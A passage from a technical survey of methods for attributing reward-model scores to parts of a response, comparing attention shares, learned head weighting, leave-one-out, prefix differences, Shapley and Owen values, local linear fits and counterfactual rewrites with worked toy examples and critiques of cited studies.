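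| Span | Share | Attribution at a score of 3.5 | Attribution at a score of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Polite opening | 20% | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Polite closing | 30% | 1.05 | −0.45 |

Every sign flips, and the correct answer goes from the most helpful part of the response to the most harmful. Lowering the scores by 3.5 instead would make all three attributions zero. This matters in practice because a reward model that scores most responses far below zero, as one Skywork model did with one-word answers, would give negative attributions to almost every token, good or bad.

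One of Chan and colleagues' three tasks avoids the difficulty because its reward has a meaningful zero. The reward for film reviews was a classifier's logit for "positive" minus its logit for "negative", so zero meant even odds between the two. For summarisation, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero has no such meaning.

Multiplying the shares by the margin would remove the arbitrary constant, but all the attributions would still have the same sign. In the toy reward, a wrong answer with a polite opening scores 1.5 and loses to a blunt correct answer by 0.5. Each part of the losing response would then receive a negative attribution, including the opening, even though the response would lose by 2 without it.

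### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating attention maps well before anyone applied them to reward models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out effects. They also shuffled the weights among the words, and searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), attention had no consistent correlation with either measure, and many alternative sets of weights gave similar outputs.

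The finding about alternative weights is the critics' best evidence. If a network gives the same output whether the weight falls on "brilliant" or on "and", a map that highlights "brilliant" doesn't show what the output depended on. The lack of correlation between attention and the other two measures, gradients and leave-one-out effects, is weaker evidence. Those two agreed well with each other, but both can miss the same thing. In the toy reward, both give zero to the opening and closing of a polite response, so an attention map that correctly highlighted them would disagree with both measures.

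Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each input, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. There may be no single set of parameters that would produce all those alternatives, in which case they reveal little about the trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed training whole networks to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights, and comparing the difference in attention with how much it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They also argued that a second valid explanation doesn't make the first one false.

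That last argument is sound if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether deleting an apology would lower a score, because two conflicting maps can't both predict the result.

Later experiments found that the answer varies with the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such imitators for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method had worked for classification, but on these tasks it failed to produce different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) changed the training instead, adding an objective that required the network to recover masked words. On one dataset, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary network's performance by 14.1 points and the modified network's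 by 66.0 points. A likely reason is that the extra objective ties each hidden state to its own word. Without it, neighbouring states can hold much the same information, so it matters little which of them receives the weight.

Most reward models probably resemble the ordinary network in this respect, because next-token training pushes hidden states to carry information about the rest of the text rather than preserve their own words. The shuffling test would be easy to run on a reward head by permuting the last token's attention weights in the last layer and recording how far the score moves relative to typical margins. If the score hardly moved, those weights could not explain it.

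### Attention and errors in a trained reward model

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, examined a reward model's attention without altering the weights. Zang trained the model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices between chatbot replies, and divided each test sequence, prompt and response together, into ten equal stages. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily from stage to stage when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the late stages when it ranked a pair wrongly. When Zang masked the sequences from the front, accuracy stayed stable at first and fell sharply only after 80% of the text was masked.

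Zang concludes that reward models focus too heavily on the end of the text, and blames left-to-right attention for cutting them off from earlier tokens. That explanation is doubtful, because left-to-right attention only stops a token from attending to later ones, so the last token can attend to the whole text. The masking result also has a simpler cause. In HH-RLHF, both responses continue the same conversation, so masking from the front starts by removing text that the two sequences share. A reward model could rank many pairs correctly from the responses alone, however evenly it spread its attention. Masking only the response, once from the front and once from the back, would distinguish between the two explanations.

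The late jumps in wrong decisions are more interesting, but this is only a correlation. Pairs that are hard to rank may differ from easy ones in length or subject, and either difference could change where the attention falls.

Zang also compares two reward models on a complaint about a delayed order. One reply apologises and promises an update within 24 hours, and the other calls the delay "beyond our control". The model that ranked the replies correctly had large negative values between conflicting words such as "expedited" and "wait", while the model that ranked them wrongly showed no clear differences. These values can't be ordinary attention weights, because softmax weights are never negative and a standard reward model processes the two replies separately, with no attention between them. The comparison instead shows a relation that Zang calculated between the two replies, in a single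 case.

Zang's remedy is to train the reward model with an additional loss, which pulls attention maps calculated from the model's queries and keys towards those of a smaller teacher model that reads both responses together. Average accuracy on six categories of unfamiliar preference pairs rose from 64.8% for a standard Bradley–Terry model to 68.1%, so attention patterns can be a useful training target. The gain doesn't validate attention shares as attributions, because the extra loss changes the model's parameters, which also changes everything else it computes.

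### Human readers as a yardstick

Another way to judge an attention map is to compare it with where people look. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one. They divided 360 prompts, each with two responses, into groups of 45 and assigned three people to each group. For every word, they recorded the total reading time, the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations. They calculated rank correlations between these measures and the attention in a range of language models, including three reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

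Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured attention differently from Chan and colleagues. For each word, they averaged over heads and summed the attention it received from all the tokens in the response, not just from the last one. They also used the layer of each model that best matched the readers, which inflates the match for every model.

Preference training did not bring the models' attention closer to human reading patterns. Attention in the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 generally matched these patterns better than attention in either its instruction-tuned version or the reward model built on it. Models of the BERT family, which process text in both directions, matched them better than left-to-right models did. The three reward models matched them more closely when given the prompt along with the response, which is what the human readers had seen.

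Word length may account for part of any match between attention and reading time. Longer words tended to have longer total reading times, with a correlation of 0.43. The models also split many long words into several tokens, and the researchers summed the attention on those tokens for each word. A long word could therefore score high on both measures without being important to either the reader or the model.

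Reading time doesn't measure approval either. People spent slightly longer per word on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones, perhaps because the rejected ones were harder to follow. The "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, and the participants' own choices agreed with them only 58% of the time.

Even a perfect match with human reading would not establish that an attribution map is faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the model's score responds to the text. If a reward model favours bold type regardless of content, a faithful map of its scores would highlight the formatting marks, which a person looking for an answer hardly notices. A map that resembled human reading would highlight the content words instead and miss the shortcut. Choosing attribution methods by their resemblance to human attention would therefore favour the maps least likely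 to reveal the faults auditors are looking for.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads assumes that all heads are equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example in which they clearly aren't. A language model reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gives high weights to the three distances in the answer (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads give high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

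Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. It gives head h in layer l a coefficient θ_{lh} and scores a source, which can be a token or a sentence, by

s_i = Σ_{l,h} θ_{lh} · Attn_{lh}(i)

where Attn_{lh}(i) is the attention that the generated text gives to source i in that head, averaged over the generated tokens. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the sources and recorded how the probability of the generated text changed. They fitted the coefficients so that adding up the scores of the remaining sources would track those changes. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, a new example needs no removals.

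AT2 was tested on three language models by scoring how much each part of a supplied document, or of the model's own written reasoning, influenced its answer. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. Another removed sources at random and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and the L1 norm of the gradient, and performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each example. It also worked well on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general training data carried over to specific tasks, and computing the scores took less than half the time of one forward pass.

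These results support both sides of the 2019 dispute. Attention weights contain information about what a model's output depends on, but a plain average can hide it, and researchers needed removal experiments to find out which heads were informative.

None of the tests involved a reward model, though the adaptation looks simple. One would use attention from the last token and fit the coefficients to changes in the score. This would address several weaknesses of Chan and colleagues' formula. The coefficients can be negative, so a token can count against the score, and they cover all layers, so an apology whose information reaches the last token in an early layer can still register. The score's arbitrary zero would no longer matter, because AT2 fits a correlation, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. But doubling every score doesn't change it either, so the attributions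 would no longer be in points of score and would need rescaling before anyone could compare them with a margin.

Some of the weaknesses would remain. Each head has one coefficient for all texts, so the method can learn that a head usually matters but not that it passed on something unusual in a particular text. A shortcut that appears in one response in a thousand would have little influence on the fit. AT2 also removes a source by blocking all attention to it and leaving the rest of the text in place. A reward model might score the response quite differently if the words were deleted instead.

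## Removing tokens and spans: leave-one-out, prefix differences and Shapley values

A removal method removes part of the response, scores what is left and compares that score with the original. It needs no gradients or attention weights, so it works on any reward model that returns a number, and each comparison uses the model's actual scores. The user has to decide what to put in the gap and which combinations of tokens or spans to remove.

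### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one unit, either a token or a span, and keeps the rest:

A_i = r(x, y) − r(x, y without i)

A positive A_i means that the score falls when unit i is removed. The reward scale's arbitrary zero cancels in the subtraction. Computing A_i for every unit in a response of N units takes N + 1 scorings. Removing a unit from one response doesn't affect its competitor's score, so A_i is also the amount by which the response's margin over its competitor falls. If a winning response has a unit whose A_i exceeds the margin, removing that unit reverses the ranking.

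"Without i" can mean at least three things: i is deleted, masked or replaced with a null token. Deleting "not" from "This mushroom is not safe to eat" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and the score change reflects the new, dangerous claim. Deletion also shortens the response, so if a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, every deleted unit will look slightly helpful. Masking, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied to their sources, keeps the token's position but stops other positions from attending to it. Replacing "not" with a null token, such as padding or a blank, leaves a visible gap, so the meaning becomes unclear instead of reversed. In some papers, "masking" means writing a mask symbol into the text, but for most reward models that symbol is just another null token.

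The size of the removed unit also changes the result. If we delete "sorry" from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the remaining sentence is ungrammatical, so the score drop combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of bad grammar. Deleting "I'm sorry, but" leaves a complete refusal, which gives a cleaner estimate of the apology's effect on the score.

In the toy reward r = 2a + 1.5(b + c − bc), the polite, correct response scores 3.5. It scores 1.5 without the correct answer, 3.5 without the opening and 3.5 without the closing. Leave-one-out therefore gives 2, 0 and 0, although removing both courtesies lowers the score by 1.5. Gradient times input gave the same three numbers, but those zeros could have come from its linear approximation. Leave-one-out computes exact score differences, so its zeros show that each courtesy adds nothing while the other is present.

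### Prefix differences

Instead of removing tokens, one can add them in reading order and watch the score change. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, a method for giving a language model token-level rewards during training, define the attribution of token t as

d_t = r(x, first t tokens) − r(x, first t − 1 tokens)

Computing these differences takes almost no extra compute. In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so a single pass over the full response produces a state for every prefix. Li and colleagues apply the reward head to all of these states. If h_t is the state at token t, then d_t = w · (h_t − h_{t−1}). When all the differences are added, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving r(x, y) − r(x, ∅), where r(x, ∅) is the score of the prompt with no response. Prefix differences are therefore complete, with the bare prompt as the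 reference input.

The reward model never learned to score the bare prompt used as the reference, because the pairwise loss compares finished responses. Li and colleagues also tried a variant that spreads the bare prompt's score evenly over the tokens, so that the total equals the full score. The token values then depend again on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so adding 5 to every score would add 0.05 to each token of a 100-token response.

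A similar problem affects every prefix. A conventional head is trained on the state at the end of a response, but prefix differences also apply it to states in the middle of sentences. Li and colleagues argue that the model naturally provides a running evaluation, but the loss trains only the final position. Part of the value assigned to the last token may therefore be a correction that occurs when the head receives the kind of state it was trained on. Appending an end marker to each prefix would reduce this error, but each prefix would then have to be scored separately.

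In the toy reward, the response consists of an opening, an answer and a closing, in that order. The running score goes from 0 to 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so the opening receives 1.5, the answer 2 and the closing 0. These attributions sum to the total score of 3.5, but the split between the opening and closing courtesies depends entirely on which comes first. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, where "Yes" receives the largest reward in the reply. The rest of the sentence repeats the confirmation in full, so a response without "Yes" might score about as well, and leave-one-out would then give the word almost nothing.

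Li and colleagues asked 20 people to judge ten sets of token rewards each, based only on whether the most important words had suitable values. The participants rated 97% of the sets as reasonable. This is evidence that the token rewards seem plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the reward model.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value removes the dependence on reading order by averaging over every order in which the units could arrive. Let v(S) be the score of a text that contains only the units in the set S. With N units in the set P, the Shapley value of unit i is

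φ_i = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ P without i

The second bracket is the change in score when unit i is added to the units already present. The first is the share of all N! orders in which exactly those units come before i. The toy reward has three units, so there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Answer adds | Opening adds | Closing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
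| Answer, opening, closing | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Answer, closing, opening | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Opening, answer, closing | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Opening, closing, answer | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Closing, answer, opening | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Closing, opening, answer | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This table contains the values for both simpler methods. The row for the reading order gives the prefix differences. A unit's leave-one-out value is what it adds in the orders where it comes last, which is zero for both the opening and the closing.

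Integrated gradients also gave 2, 0.75 and 0.75 for this reward, but gave the two courtesies 1.0 and 0.5 when bc² replaced bc. The Shapley values stay at 0.75 each because they depend only on the scores of the eight possible responses, which are the same for both formulas. With a real reward model, removal methods likewise never use the score of a point halfway between two words, though they do use the scores of some very odd texts.

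### Redundancy and interaction

Now suppose the reward model pays for politeness only when a response has both courtesies:

r₃ = 2a + 1.5bc

The full response still scores 3.5, but removing either courtesy now lowers the score to 2. Leave-one-out therefore attributes 1.5 points to the opening and 1.5 to the closing, although removing both lowers the score by only 1.5. With 2 points for the answer, the attributions add up to 5 instead of 3.5, because leave-one-out counts the joint effect twice.

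| Method | Either courtesy earns the 1.5 points | Only both together earn the 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2, 0, 0 (total 2) | 2, 1.5, 1.5 (total 5) |
| Prefix differences | 2, 1.5, 0 (total 3.5) | 2, 0, 1.5 (total 3.5) |
| Shapley values | 2, 0.75, 0.75 (total 3.5) | 2, 0.75, 0.75 (total 3.5) |

(Each cell lists the answer, the opening and the closing.)

Leave-one-out understates the effect of features that can replace one another and overstates the effect of features that only work together. Both kinds are common in chatbot responses. Removing one apology from a reply that apologises three times may not lower its score. In Markdown, the formatting code that many chatbots write, bold text needs a pair of asterisks on each side, so removing either pair destroys the formatting and each pair gets credit for the whole effect.

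Shapley values have the right total in both columns, but they are identical even though the two reward models would respond differently to the same edit. Removing the politeness bonus requires deleting both courtesies in the first case but only one in the second. Leave-one-out is therefore the better way to predict the effect of a single deletion, even if its values don't add up to the right total. To measure how much of the score politeness accounts for, it is better to remove both courtesies together.

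Removing pairs also reveals which situation applies. For units i and j, compute

I_ij = r(y) − r(y without i) − r(y without j) + r(y without both)

For the opening and the closing, this value is 3.5 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 2 = −1.5 in the original reward, where they are redundant because either one is enough. It is 3.5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1.5 in the new reward, where they raise the score only when both are present. A value of zero would mean that the two effects add up when the rest of the response is in place. Ten sentences have 45 pairs, which is few enough to compute, while 100 tokens have 4,950.

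### Shapley values on a reward model

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for a reward model's score and uses them as token-level or span-level rewards in training. The units are single tokens for very short responses, phrases identified by a grammatical parser for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. To compute v(S), the method keeps the units in S in their original positions and fills the other positions with empty spaces.

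One of their examples continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were" by calling the scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The method gave "moving" 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2, and gave every word of the critical phrase a negative value. An attention map can't show this difference in sign. The individual values are less convincing, since "sit" received −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5. The score comes from a sentiment classifier, not from a model trained on preferences.

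SCAR defines the value of the empty set as zero, which works for a classifier but not for a reward with an arbitrary scale. Because v(∅) enters each unit's value with weight 1/N, setting it to 0 when the blank text would score s adds s/N to every attribution. If we subtract 5 from every score in the toy reward, the blank text scores −5. With v(∅) still set to 0, the three values become 0.33, −0.92 and −0.92 instead of 2, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences between units stay the same, but the courtesies now appear harmful. Scoring the blank text and using the result as v(∅) would fix this with one extra evaluation.

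Exact Shapley values require scoring all 2^N subsets of N units, so Cao and colleagues use Owen values instead. The method first arranges the units in nested groups. When it evaluates a unit, it tries different subsets of that unit's own group but keeps or removes every other group as a whole. This reduces the number of evaluations to roughly N².

| Method | Scorings for 100 tokens | Scorings for 10 sentences |
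|---|---|---|
| Prefix differences | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out plus all pairs | 5,051 | 56 |
| Owen values | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10³⁰ | 1,024 |

Even a quadratic-time method is slow inside a training loop, because every new response needs its own attributions. Faster approximations matter more as responses get longer. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when the units were tokens and 7 when they were phrases.

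Owen values don't always equal Shapley values, although *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which also uses them, states that they provably do. Suppose a response has three courtesies and any one of them earns the full 1.5 points. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If two of them form a group and the third stands alone, the Owen method first splits the credit equally between the groups, giving the third 0.75 and the other two 0.375 each. Cao and colleagues accurately describe Owen values as an approximation, and the grouping is another choice that can change the heat map.

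### A local linear model

Koo and colleagues treat attribution as a regression problem. They create versions of the response with different tokens masked, score each version and fit a linear model to the scores. Let z_i be 1 if token i is present and 0 if it isn't. The attributions are the coefficients φ_i that minimise

Σ π(z) · [r(text with mask z) − φ₀ − Σ φ_i z_i]²

where the outer sum runs over the masked texts and π(z) is the weight of each one. LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output near one input, gives more weight to texts that resemble the original. SHAP, a family of methods and a software package, can choose the weights so that the regression returns Shapley values.

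The weights affect the result as much as the masks do. If all eight versions of the toy response count equally, the fit gives 2, 0.75 and 0.75, with φ₀ = 0.375, and misses every score by 0.375. No linear model can do better overall, because it has no term for the two courtesies together. If only the full response and the three single removals count, the fit matches all four scores exactly and gives 2, 0 and 0, the same values as leave-one-out. A LIME map of a reward score therefore lies somewhere between these two answers, depending on how narrowly the user defines "near".

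Koo and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the response "I like apples" using invented scores. The full text scores 2.1, the fully masked text 0, and the six partial texts between 0.3 and 1.7. The Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which sum to 2.1 apart from rounding. Two of the printed intermediate steps use different scores, but the final values are right. Leave-one-out on the same scores gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, a total of 2.4, so each word adds slightly more when both other words are present than it does on average.

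For training, Koo and colleagues turn the token values into shares with a softmax and multiply each share by the score. This loses the two main advantages of removal methods, because the softmax removes the negative sign from harmful tokens' values and the result depends on the score's arbitrary zero point, as with attention shares.

They also noticed that almost all their reward maps gave high importance to the last token, and suspected that this was because the reward model was trained on the state at that position. If so, the maps are faithful but unhelpful. Altering the end marker may well change the score a great deal simply because the reward head takes its input from that position, whatever the quality of the answer. Keeping the end marker fixed, as with integrated gradients, would avoid the problem.

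### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these methods is that they use a reward model to score incomplete texts, although it was trained on preferences between finished responses. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) argues that earlier methods give inaccurate rewards for partial sequences because those sequences lie outside the training distribution. Zhang, who helped develop SCAR, presents it as the solution because it divides the score of a complete response. But SCAR calculates this division by scoring texts with gaps in them, so the objection applies to it as well, and these texts read less naturally than prefixes, which resemble unfinished responses.

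Of these methods, Shapley values rely on the most damaged texts. Leave-one-out never removes more than one sentence, but the Shapley formula gives every size of S the same total weight. In a response with 20 sentences, half of that weight therefore falls on comparisons that start from fewer than ten sentences.

That doesn't make leave-one-out safe. Suppose that any gap, whether one unit or three, lowers the toy score by a total of 1 point. Leave-one-out then gives 3, 1 and 1, because it attributes the full point of damage to every unit. The Shapley values are 2.33, 1.08 and 1.08, because only the last unit added gets credit for closing the final gap. If the damage is instead 0.5 points per gap, both methods overstate every unit by 0.5. The size of each method's error depends on how the damage accumulates, which can differ between reward models.

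Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume partial texts have meaningful scores, and warn that this assumption fails for rule-based rewards that check only a final answer. They would prefer to define v(S) as the expected score when the units in S stay fixed and the language model in training writes the rest, so that the reward model scores only finished text. This would require many samples for each subset, and a left-to-right model isn't designed to fill a gap so that it fits the words that follow. The measured effect would also depend on what the language model tends to write. If it usually apologises, it will often replace a missing apology with a new one, and the measured effect will shrink even though the reward model still rewards apologies as much as before.

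Removing whole sentences instead of individual tokens takes less computation. Many responses also still read naturally after losing a sentence, while few do after losing a random third of their tokens. However, a sentence-level map can't show which word in the sentence mattered.

Koo and colleagues treat attributions as noisy estimates and search for the mix of attribution methods that works best in training. This approach suits attributions with random errors, but the errors caused by leaving gaps in the text are probably systematic. If a reward model consistently gives lower scores to texts with blanks, averaging over more blanked texts won't remove the bias.

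One could measure how much the gap itself lowers the score by removing words that should hardly matter, such as an optional "that", with the same deletion or null token. If removing a neutral word typically lowers the score by 0.4 points, a 0.5-point drop for "sorry" means little. A fluent rewrite without the word would leave no gap.

### Removing the question, the steps or the answer

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed much larger parts of the input in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They tested four models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Two were process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All four estimate whether a solution is correct, so the results may not carry over to models trained on preferences.

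The researchers took 32 solutions per question and removed the question, the first half of the solution steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They recorded the absolute change in the smaller Skywork model's score. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Leaving only the final answer changed it most, partly because this removes nearly the whole solution.

They also tested whether the models could still pick good solutions. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. The table shows the average accuracy over four benchmarks with eight solutions per problem. In the "wrong question" condition, the researchers shuffled the questions so that they no longer matched the solutions.

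| What the reward model read | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.0% | 65.8% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| No second half of the steps | 64.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question | 65.2% | 64.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
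| One solution, no reward model | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models score solutions on consistency, not on whether they actually solve the problem. The Skywork results are too close together to support a firm conclusion. Selection raised accuracy by only about two points, and on one benchmark of 500 problems the smaller model's selections were more accurate with the second half of every solution removed (87.0%) than with full solutions (84.6%). The Llama results are clearer, and they show an effect that is not negligible. Without the question, the outcome model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained, as much as it lost without the first half of the steps.

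The models do use the question, since both Llama models chose slightly worse with mismatched questions than with no reward model. Combined with the small effect of removing the question alone, this looks like the redundancy in the toy reward. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a reward model can recover much of the question from the steps. The small effect of removal therefore doesn't mean that the question has little influence when it is present.

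In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on simple word problems. They interpreted this as sensitivity to consistency. But changing the numbers in the problem makes a correct solution wrong, so a good reward model should change its score.

Given only the first half of each solution, the Llama outcome model kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points of improvement, so its scores for fragments were still informative. Both Skywork models lost their entire advantage. Unfamiliarity with fragments probably doesn't explain that loss, because process reward models are trained to score unfinished solutions. The decisive mistakes may have been in the missing half. When performance falls after text is removed, the reward model may have lost information it needed or been unable to handle the remaining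 text, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two.

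## Counterfactual edits and what they measure

A counterfactual edit avoids the damage that removal does to a text, because the reward model scores a complete response. A person, or more often a language model, rewrites the response so that one chosen feature changes and the rest stays as close to the original as possible. If y′ is the edited response, the effect of the edit is

r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

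The effect of a counterfactual edit is the original response's score minus the edited response's score. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into a probability, so an effect of 0.5 means a 62% chance that the original is preferred.

An edit effect is measured relative to whatever the rewriter wrote in place of a feature, rather than relative to a gap, as when a word is removed. Edit effects also lack completeness, meaning that the effects of editing a response's apology, formatting and length don't have to add up to its score or to anything else.

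### One apology, four edits

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a lamp after 40 days. The chatbot replies, "I'm sorry for the trouble. Our return period is 30 days, so we can't refund the lamp, but the two-year warranty covers any fault." An auditor wants to know how much the apology adds to the reward model's score. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Version | Score | Effect | Changes besides the apology |
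|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | – | – |
| Opening deleted | 2.4 | 0.6 | The reply is five words shorter and begins with the return period |
| Opening masked with null tokens | 1.7 | 1.3 | The length stays the same, but the text starts with a gap |
| Opening replaced by "Here is the return policy." | 2.6 | 0.4 | The word count stays the same, but the reply gains an announcement |
| Whole reply rewritten without an apology | 2.9 | 0.1 | The wording, tone and sentence structure all change |

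The full rewrite reads: "The return period for this lamp is 30 days, so a refund is no longer possible. The two-year warranty, however, still covers any fault." Like the original, it is 24 words long, but it is more formal and no longer uses "we".

All four scores follow from the same assumptions. The apology adds 0.5 points, the five extra words add 0.1, a gap subtracts 0.8, the announcement adds 0.1 and the rewriter's polish adds 0.4. Deletion therefore lowers the score by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 points, and the full rewrite lowers it by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. None of the four effects equals the apology's 0.5 points, and an auditor with a real reward model would see only the totals.

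The best edit depends on what the auditor wants to know. Replacing the apology with the neutral sentence is a good test of whether the apology itself raises the score, because everything after the opening stays the same. The full rewrite is closer to what would happen if the developer trained the chatbot to stop apologising, since the chatbot would probably change its other wording too.

### Contrastive explanations

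An edit can also show what a ranking depends on. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues start with a pair of responses in which the reward model scores y₊ above y₋. They ask GPT-4o to make the winner worse and the loser better along each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each response, GPT-4o first lists the words that bear on each attribute, then rewrites the response once per attribute, concentrating its changes around those words. This gives 30 edited texts for each pair.

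The reward model compares each edited text with the unedited rival. If the ranking flips, so that r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋) or r(x, y₋′) > r(x, y₊), the edited text is a counterfactual. If the ranking holds, it is a semifactual, which shows that the model would have made the same choice despite the edit. The term "counterfactual edit" is broader and covers any such rewrite, whether or not the ranking flips. If the lamp reply had a rival that scored 2.5, deleting the apology would give a counterfactual at 2.4, and using the neutral sentence instead would give a semifactual at 2.6.

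The 2024 experiments used three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and 150 pairs from each of three datasets. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of the harmlessness pairs, 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 33% of the pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses were much longer. When GPT-4o made random changes instead, the figures were 22%, 21% and 4%, mainly because random changes rarely improve a losing response enough to make it win.

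Without the instruction to work around the listed words, which kept the edits local, the share of helpfulness pairs with a semifactual for both responses fell from 74% to 13%. In the other 87%, at least one response had only edits that flipped the ranking, so its edits couldn't show which attributes mattered less.

To describe each reward model's behavior across many pairs, Jiang and colleagues calculate each attribute's preference flip rate, the share of pairs in which editing that attribute reverses the model's preference. They then rank the 15 attributes by flip rate for each model. For edits to the winning responses in the harmlessness data, two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.68, while the third model's rankings correlated only 0.16 and 0.10 with theirs. The third model was the only one trained on that dataset, and its preferences flipped most often after edits involving harmful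 content, direct answers, private information and neutrality. The method therefore detected a difference in training that the researchers already knew about.

Editing winning answers and editing losing answers produced different attribute rankings for the same model, with correlations between the two rankings ranging from 0.03 to 0.49. The changes that make a good answer lose are therefore often not the ones that make a bad answer win.

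A flip rate depends on the score margin between the paired responses as well as on the size of the edit's effect. An edit that changes the score by 0.5 points flips every pair whose margin is below 0.5 and no others, so the same reward model will look more sensitive on a dataset of close pairs. The prompts also give GPT-4o the scores and instruct it to write a response that is worse or better overall as well as on the named attribute. A high flip rate for clarity may therefore partly reflect a general loss of quality.

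The local examples were useful for finding specific faults. In one pair about betting on dog fights, an edit meant to make the reply less appropriate inserted "the hell", and the score rose. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 replies with the same insertion and tested five reward models. The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of cases. The other two, with 8 billion parameters each, did so in 30% and 15%.

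A fixed list of attributes can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* has since replaced the list with candidate explanations drawn from the differences between high- and low-scoring responses.

### Rewriting twice

In the lamp example, the full rewrite understated the apology's effect because the rewriter improved the text in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by rewriting each response twice. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) estimates the average effect of an attribute, such as positive sentiment or length, over a whole dataset.

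The naive estimate of an attribute's effect is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that lack it. This mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of anything correlated with it. If the negative reviews in a dataset have more typos, a reward model that penalises typos but is unaffected by sentiment will seem to reward positive sentiment.

Comparing a review with a single rewrite of it avoids comparing different reviews, but the rewrite also changes things other than the chosen attribute. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter, and it corrects typos even when told to change only that attribute. Part of the score difference between the original and the rewrite therefore comes from the corrections.

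RATE instead compares the rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the attribute. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. Let Re₁ be a rewrite that gives a response the attribute and Re₀ one that takes it away. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the estimated effect for a response that originally has the attribute is

δ = r(Re₁(Re₀(y))) − r(Re₀(y))

and for a response that lacks it,

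δ = r(Re₁(y)) − r(Re₀(Re₁(y)))

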